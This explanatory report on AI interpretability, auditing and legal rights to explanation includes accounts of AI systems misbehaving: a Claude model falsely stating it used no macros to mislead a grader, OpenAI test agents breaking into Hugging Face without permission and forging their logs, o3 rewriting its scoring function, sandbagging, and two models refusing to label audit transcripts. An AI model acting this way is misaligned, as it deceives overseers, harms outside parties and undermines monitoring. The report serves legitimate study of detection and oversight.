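Outside auditing games, developers and auditors usually don't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is, and nobody grades their reports. They also decide for themselves how long to study an explanation.

### Data scientists and their charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use charts to examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, so software can chart each effect directly. The other five used SHAP charts of a more complex model.

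The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as software might do to fill in missing values. This made the model's predictions spike at 38. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Only four of the 11 questioned the ages. One participant saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

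Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts altered to make the least important features look the most important. These people were less confident in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they rated it about as ready for release. Across both groups, about two-thirds gave it a high rating for readiness. When the researchers asked what the score on each type of chart meant, no more than 5.6% of people described it accurately, and roughly half did not understand it at all.

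Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later tested whether practitioners would do better without the charts. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, they gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about similar data and models.

| Tools provided | Correct answers | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming notebook | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| Charts of an additive model | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 |
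| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 41.7% | 4.6 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%. People with interpretability tools scored only slightly higher. The experiment suggests that people who receive a finished chart tend to accept the first plausible answer. Interactive features did not prevent this, and participants found them tiring to use. The experiment does not show that charts contain nothing useful, because people with the ordinary notebook could still make charts by writing code, and the hints gave them some help.

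More accurate participants tended to be less confident in their answers and more suspicious of the data. Participants who found their tools easier to use put in less effort. Engineers may therefore work less carefully if a developer gives them the charts they find easiest. However, both studies used fairly simple models and tables of data about people, so they are only indirect evidence about investigations of language models.

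### From a strange reply to the training data

Investigations of language models often begin with behaviour that nobody planned to test for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered a distressed English message in Russian, and Anthropic's researchers had several possible explanations. The message mentioned vodka, which might have prompted the switch to Russian. The model might also have detected something unusual in the user's English, or its training might have been faulty.

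Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first read the natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of the model's activations throughout the transcript. Single claims in these descriptions are often false, so the researchers looked for themes that recurred at many tokens. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian rather than English.

The researchers then changed "vodka" to "champagne" and ran the prompt again. The model still replied in Russian, so its reply did not depend on the word "vodka". The researchers could not identify the cause from this edit, since other details in the message might have been enough to produce the same reply.

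Next, they examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. If the NLA's references to foreign languages were made up, they should have included the wrong languages too. Because all five transcripts ended in a switch, the count does not show how often similar descriptions appear when a model goes on to reply in English.

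The descriptions often named the language before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data included prompts translated into English and paired with responses left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect slight signs of a user's "real" language and reply in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs. To prove that these examples caused the behaviour, a developer would need to retrain the model without them and check whether it stopped switching languages.

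The written account of the case is useful because it includes the checks as well as the descriptions, so a reader can see which explanation the prompt edit ruled out and what the researchers found in the data. The faulty examples also gave Anthropic something to fix. The descriptions may not have been essential, since Karvonen and colleagues found that newer Claude models could often guess the published cause when told only about the behaviour.

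In another of Anthropic's investigations, Claude Mythos Preview was told during training to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. According to the NLA descriptions, this line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work. The model's intention is hard to verify, but anyone can compare the statement with the program and see that it is false. A developer could correct the grading on that basis, without first establishing what caused the behavior.

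### An outside inquiry with AI assistants

Outside investigators face different problems, as an inquiry into an incident at OpenAI showed. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks cooperated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done and why.

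According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three spent six days on site over three visits. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens.

The investigators could not read this much material themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, and OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens per minute. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings.

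The agents also made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had written an innocent-looking description of a harmful change to someone else's code, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Some of the agents in the incident had also used GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed such a lie.

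METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that such an inquiry would have been impossible in six days without AI. The investigators checked what they could by hand. They also tried to trace each of 100 randomly chosen messages to a transcript, to find out whether they had enough of the evidence. They estimated from this that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

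This check was valuable because OpenAI had selected the evidence. It first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196, which led the investigators to revise their report substantially. Even complete transcripts would not have been fully reliable, because the agents had experimented with falsifying their own records. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better forgeries.

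In *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the blogger James Henry points out that METR's report never mentions activations or interpretability. He argues that the main model seemed unreadable partly because nobody had read its internal activity. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so the investigators could not examine its activations or even send it a prompt. Describing every activation in such long transcripts would also have been impractical with current NLAs, but descriptions of a few important moments might have helped with questions that the agents' written reasoning left open.

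The inquiry's scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so METR could describe what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but could not trace the behaviour to its source as Anthropic did with the Russian reply. In the private report that OpenAI saw, METR quoted more than 100 passages from the chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

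More inquiries of this kind are likely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents involving the company's own models partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company planned to have METR review these incidents independently. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If that includes access to the models, these evaluators could test explanations by editing prompts instead of relying on transcripts alone.

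### How reliable are AI auditors?

METR's doubts about its assistants prompted Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, to test AI auditors on transcripts that people had already checked for misbehaviour. Some contained reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and others contained sandbagging. The auditors included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

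When Hall and Thompson allowed false alarms on 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Some of the cases were easy. For example, every auditor recognised it as cheating when OpenAI's o3 altered the function that scored its work and explained in its chain of thought that every answer would now pass. The sandbagging cases were partly artificial, since researchers typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing mentions of the instruction from its reasoning. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts, though Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have solved this.

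Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable when it is essential to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. An estimate can correct for the auditor's errors, provided that its error rates are known:

share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose an auditor with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 800 of 10,000 transcripts. The formula gives (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, so about 400 transcripts are bad. The auditor has caught 320 of them, missed 80 and raised 480 false alarms. A developer could use the 4% to judge whether a new version of a model cheats less than the old one. Someone who had to find all 400 bad transcripts would still need to separate the 320 from the false alarms and search the 9,200 unflagged transcripts for the other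 80.

The correction works only if the error rates measured on the labelled transcripts also apply to the new ones. When misbehaviour is rare, even small errors in those rates can make the estimate unreliable. If the real false alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the estimate in this example would fall from 4% to 2.7%. For a behaviour that occurred in one transcript in 1,000, an error of that size would be much larger than the rate the developer wanted to measure.

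### Alarms based on activations

AI auditors have to read every transcript, which is slow and expensive. A probe costs much less to run because it only does a simple calculation on activations the model has already produced. It turns each activation into a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A numeric alarm is the shortest explanation format and gives the least information about what happened.

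Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking. To find a signal for them to detect, the researchers used simple artificial examples of code and a method called difference in means. In its basic form, the method works like this:

v = average activation on examples of cheating − average activation on similar honest examples

score = a · v

Here, a is a new activation, and the score is high when a points in the same direction as v. To find out what the signal represented, the researchers searched internet text for the highest scores. They found passages about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and about an AI system that cheated by hiding information in images.

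These passages are good evidence that the signal is related to cheating, but they describe cheating by others. An agent might therefore produce a high score while it reads about cheating or works out how to prevent it. A high score, like an entry in a feature list, also does not show that the signal affected what the model did.

Goodfire tested three open models on three sets of tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and tasks. It counted copying a remembered solution as reward hacking when the model had been told to solve the problem, so many of these cases were much less serious than an attack on another company. When a behaviour is this common, at least half of a probe's alarms would be correct even if it raised them at random, so judging a probe requires knowing how often it raises false alarms on honest runs.

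Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed, and worked on kinds of data they had not been trained on. It suggests using them to pause runs while an agent is cheating and to find tasks that encourage cheating, such as ones that are impossible to complete honestly. Finding such tasks does not require every alarm to be right. If most runs on one task set off the probe and few runs on similar tasks do, a developer has good reason to check whether the task is broken.

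According to Lindsey, Anthropic has begun to base some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When such a monitor raises an alarm, it could also give the reviewer text that suggests what to look for, though the text could be wrong.

Monitors that read the chain of thought also remain useful. Henry quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, had it been running during the July incident. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the judgement after it knew what to look for. The alert's value also depends on how many false alerts the team would have received that week.

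### Acting on an alarm

An overseer learns from an alarm which run to examine and roughly when something may have gone wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a detection can trigger either an automatic safeguard or human review. These responses need different amounts of evidence.

If a probe's score rises sharply while a coding agent is fixing a program, software could pause the agent immediately, because a pause is easy to reverse. But with a false alarm rate of 5%, the software would interrupt 500 of every 10,000 honest runs. The developer should therefore measure the error rates on similar work before choosing the score that triggers a pause, and again after changing the model, since further training can change what its activations represent.

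The reviewer then needs the part of the transcript where the score rose, the agent's instructions, and its changes to the program. If the agent rewrote a test so that it always passes, the reviewer can confirm the problem without knowing anything about activations. If the changes look harmless, the reviewer also needs to know what examples the developer used to build the probe, because the agent might merely have been reading a warning about cheating when the score rose.

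A high score alone does not justify claiming that a model intended to deceive someone or removing part of its training data. Investigators first need to test other explanations, for example by rerunning the task with a changed instruction. They can do this only if the developer has kept the prompts, the records of the agent's actions and a working copy of the model. A developer may have good reason to lock the model away after a dangerous incident, as OpenAI did, but unless it gives investigators secure access, they will have to rely on the transcripts, including any that the agents have altered.

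## What regulators, users and people affected by decisions need

People whose loan or job applications an AI model has rejected can seldom run the model, let alone read its activations. They depend on what the law makes the lender or employer tell them. The main disclosure duties come from the EU's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and US credit law. These laws mostly specify what the recipient must be able to learn and leave the format to the company.

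| Rule | Reader | What the reader must receive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using a high-risk system | Instructions, including how to interpret outputs | Not yet in application |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Person assigned to oversee the system | The means to understand, override and stop it | Not yet in application |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | In application, with doubtful effect |
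| GDPR | Person subject to an automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved | In application |
| US credit law | Person refused credit | Specific reasons | In application, but the regulator has withdrawn its guidance on AI |

None of these rules gives someone who merely asks a chatbot for advice a right to have the answer explained.

### Instructions for organisations and their staff

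The EU AI Act calls a system's developer the provider and its user the deployer. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, to make the systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86* pages give the Act's text as amended in July 2026.

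The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose hiring model produces only a score could argue that it has no such features to describe. The accuracy figures may be more useful than that description, since a recruiter who knows that the model does badly on career changers has a reason to read those CVs more carefully.

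Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output with the tools available, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Being aware of this tendency does not necessarily help people catch errors. In Yao's experiment with news items, a warning seemed to reduce agreement with the AI's correct advice as much as with its incorrect advice. A provider could display a similar warning to satisfy a checklist and change very little. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with tests of whether oversight works, which take more resources and depend on the setting. Such tests could measure over-reliance and wrongful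 overrides.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this for policing and border control. Separate checks can catch a mistake even if neither person understands how the system reached its answer.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the Annex III uses include employment and credit assessment. Until Articles 13 and 14 apply, the Act's main rule about staff knowledge is Article 4, which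 requires companies to support AI literacy but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Omnibus did not postpone this article, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right yet.

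The exemption for older systems covers the whole Act except its list of prohibited practices. Read literally, it means a private lender that kept using an unchanged system from 2026 would never have to give its customers an explanation under Article 86. It will probably take official guidance or a court ruling to settle whether this reading is correct.

For now, the GDPR is the more dependable source of a right to an explanation in the EU. Its main limitation is that it covers only automated decisions, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI's output. The boundary is not always obvious. According to CDBF's Swiss commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, an earlier EU ruling treated a company's credit score as an automated decision in itself. A similar question might arise if a recruiter nearly always followed the hiring model's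 score.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result. The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on what the GDPR requires companies to explain.

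According to CDBF, the administrative court in Vienna had wanted the company to disclose the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the customer's value for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The company would also have had to list other people's scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's.

According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise or intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

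This comes close to recommending counterfactuals, but it does not make them compulsory, and an invented example shows why the choice of counterfactual matters. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 480 + 5 × years at current address − 40 × missed payments

and accepts anyone who scores at least 500. An applicant who has lived at the same address for four years and has one missed payment on record scores 460. Most people could follow this formula, but not one with hundreds of factors. The lender could instead tell the applicant, "Without the missed payment, we would have accepted you." If the applicant never missed a payment, this identifies the record to dispute. The lender could also truthfully say, "If you had lived at your address for 12 years, we would have accepted you." That gives the applicant nothing to dispute and eight years to wait.

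The GDPR gives people a right to contest an automated decision, and the ruling links the explanation to that right. The lender should therefore choose the explanation according to its purpose. An applicant needs to know about records that might be wrong and criteria that might be unlawful to contest a decision, but needs to know what can change to succeed next time.

The ruling also requires something like faithfulness, since the company must describe the principles it "actually applied". If the word "women's" had caused the rejection, the hiring model's rationale about team leadership would fail this standard, but the employer might not know that without testing the model.

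### Trade secrets and gaming

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that disclosing its calculations would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that raises this objection must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that Austria can no longer apply its general exception for trade secrets, although the exception is still in its statutes. The customer may therefore get a short explanation in plain language, while the authority can get the formula to check it against.

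Even short explanations can reveal part of a formula. In the invented example, anyone who saw both counterfactuals could work out that one missed payment removes more points than seven years at the same address add. A competitor who collected thousands of counterfactuals could reconstruct much of the model. This risk is a better reason to limit how many counterfactuals one person can request than to refuse to give any.

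Companies also worry that applicants will game the system. The risk depends on the factor. A person who starts paying on time after learning that missed payments matter has become a better borrower, while deleting a word from a CV can change the score without making the applicant a better programmer. But if deleting "women's" changes the decision, the problem is the employer's model, and secrecy would mainly protect the employer from a discrimination claim.

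### Specific reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the duty to give reasons is much older than modern AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. Jones Day's *CFPB Guidance Puts Creditors on Notice About AI-Involved Adverse Actions* (2023) stresses that the reasons must be accurate and specific whether or not the lender uses AI.

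The usual format is a short list of factors. According to the regulation's official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that four years was too short. The list is roughly a saliency map reduced to its strongest entries, without colours, numbers or the direction of each factor's effect.

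The commentary accepts more than one way to select the reasons from a credit score. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. With invented averages, the two methods give the applicant in the earlier example different main reasons:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
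|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 20 | 30 | 10 | 65 | 45 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −10 | 30 | −30 | 10 |

The first method puts missed payments at the top of its list, and the second puts length of residence there. Both lists are accurate, but an applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment would be more likely to notice the error from the first list. The choice of comparison group has the same effect here as the choice of baseline in integrated gradients.

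The CFPB (2023), the federal consumer finance regulator, said in a circular that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from its sample checklist if none of them accurately described the real reasons for a decision. The circular is now on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list, along with many documents that the agency withdrew in May 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the agency's instruction that it should not enforce or rely on the listed guidance during its review. According to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, the agency might reissue some of it later.

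The withdrawal did not remove the duty, which comes from the Act and the regulation, so a lender that gave an inaccurate reason from a checklist would still risk breaking the law. But lenders no longer have an official statement of how the duty applies to complex models, and a regulator that has withdrawn its own interpretation seems less likely to enforce it. WBK notes that the regulator also withdrew a 2012 bulletin at the same time, which affirmed that a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effect on different groups. The reasons given to one applicant cannot reveal such an effect.

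### Which explanations people prefer

Many researchers favour counterfactuals for people affected by decisions, and CDBF calls them a good way to comply with the Court of Justice's ruling. Consumers seem less enthusiastic. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 216 Americans and then another 960.

Each question described a consumer who had seen a targeted advert or applied for a loan, and offered two explanations of the outcome. One was a counterfactual and the other ranked features by importance. One-sided rankings listed only features that contributed to the decision, while two-sided rankings also listed features that counted against it. From the answers, Ramon and colleagues estimated how much people valued each format. If the values of formats A and B are a and b, then, other things being equal,

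probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

The table applies this formula to their average values.

| Decision explained | One-sided ranking preferred to counterfactual | Two-sided ranking preferred to counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted advert | 77% | 53% |
| Approved loan for a laptop | 72% | 86% |
| Approved mortgage | 80% | 83% |
| Refused loan, first survey | 46% | 44% |
| Refused loan for a laptop | 55% | 57% |
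| Refused mortgage | 49% | 49% |

People clearly disliked counterfactuals after an approval, when these told them how they could have been refused. After a refusal, the formats did not differ significantly in popularity, so the surveys do not show that people preferred counterfactuals in that case either.

For loan decisions, respondents also preferred specific details to broad categories, which fits the US requirement for specific reasons. In most scenarios, they chose explanations with six features over those with three, so a company that gives a single counterfactual may be offering less than people want.

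The surveys measured only preference, and respondents chose on behalf of an imaginary consumer. A short quiz tested whether they understood the formats, but nobody tested whether they could have used the explanations to contest a decision. Popularity is a weak reason to choose a format, as the chest X-ray experiment showed, and it matters mainly because people may ignore an explanation they dislike.

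### What supervisors need

A supervisor, such as a banking regulator or data protection authority, has to judge a whole system and often compare it with others. Accurate explanations of thousands of individual decisions may not help, because a bias like the hiring model's may show up only when someone compares many applications.

Comparable evidence requires a common test. Suppose a regulator sends the same 10,000 pairs of CVs to two employers' models, with the CVs in each pair differing only in the applicant's apparent sex, and calculates

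gap = (pairs where only the man succeeds − pairs where only the woman succeeds) ÷ all pairs

At the first employer, only the man succeeds in 25 pairs and only the woman in 15, a gap of 0.1 percentage points that could easily be due to chance. At the second, the numbers are 280 and 20, a gap of 2.6 points that is unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator can repeat the test without having to trust either employer's account of its model. The result does not show what caused the gap, so the second employer would still need explanations to find out what to fix.

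Individual explanations are much harder to compare. If one lender selects its reasons by comparing an applicant with people who just passed, and another by comparing the applicant with all applicants, their lists may differ because of the method rather than the models. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors worldwide, warns that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. It points out that most rules on how banks manage their models do not mention explainability, but imply it by requiring documentation, validation and independent review.

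The paper suggests that supervisors may sometimes have to accept a better-performing model that is harder to explain, provided the bank has adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, it suggests restricting where banks can use them or setting a minimum for the amount they calculate. Accepting a less explainable model is sensible where the supervisor can measure its performance against later events, such as loan defaults. It would be harder to justify for hiring, where an employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done.

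The AI Office, the European Union's AI supervisor, has stronger powers than any individual. It can order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain them and keep relevant data, and it can appoint outside experts. Companies that supply misleading information risk fines. These powers cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

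Under the amended Act, bodies that enforce rights such as non-discrimination can also get access to companies' documentation through the national authorities, in accessible language and machine-readable format. This is one of the few places where the Act specifies a format. Machine-readable files let an authority compare many companies automatically, a task that would be very slow with scanned reports.

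Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also agree to write a model report for the AI Office before they release one of the most capable general-purpose models. The report describes the model and how the developer expects it to behave, gives the results of the developer's risk evaluations, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any reports from independent evaluators, and random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations.

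Random samples let the AI Office form its own view of results that the developer has summarised. METR's inquiry at OpenAI showed how much the selection of evidence can matter. However, the developer still chooses many of the tests, so two model reports may not be comparable. A model that recognised the tests could also produce reassuring samples, even if the developer drew them at random.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers' duties apply whether or not they sign. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", although developers can show that they meet their duties by relying on a code that the EU has judged adequate. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that enforcement of these duties began on 2 August 2026.

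### Explanations that inform nobody

An employer could answer a request under Article 86 like this: "An AI system assessed your qualifications and experience. A recruiter considered its assessment along with other factors." The reply mentions the AI's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but it would not help the applicant find an error or decide whether to complain.

The European consumer organisation BEUC warns in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without clear guidelines, the right to explanation could become "a purely formal obligation". It argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling should guide how Article 86 of the AI Act is interpreted, and that an explanation must tell people enough to recognise a possible violation of their rights. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request,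 and to give reasons if they refuse an explanation. It proposes that people should be able to request an explanation first, then complain to a supervisory authority if the explanation suggests a breach of the Act.

Linking explanations to complaints would give companies a reason to make the explanations useful. BEUC also hopes that explanations will reveal biased data or inadequate validation, but that is too much to expect from a letter about one decision. A supervisor with access to the system is far better placed to find such faults, and complaints can help it decide where to look. Spillner and colleagues found that people often barely glance at explanations, and those who automatically receive a standard letter after every decision may stop reading them.

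Regulators could test whether a company's explanations work before relying on them. They could collect past refusals caused by a wrong record and ask volunteers to find the error in each applicant's file. Half the volunteers would also receive the company's explanation. If that half found the error no more often than the others, the explanation would not have served its legal purpose, even if the volunteers said it was clear.
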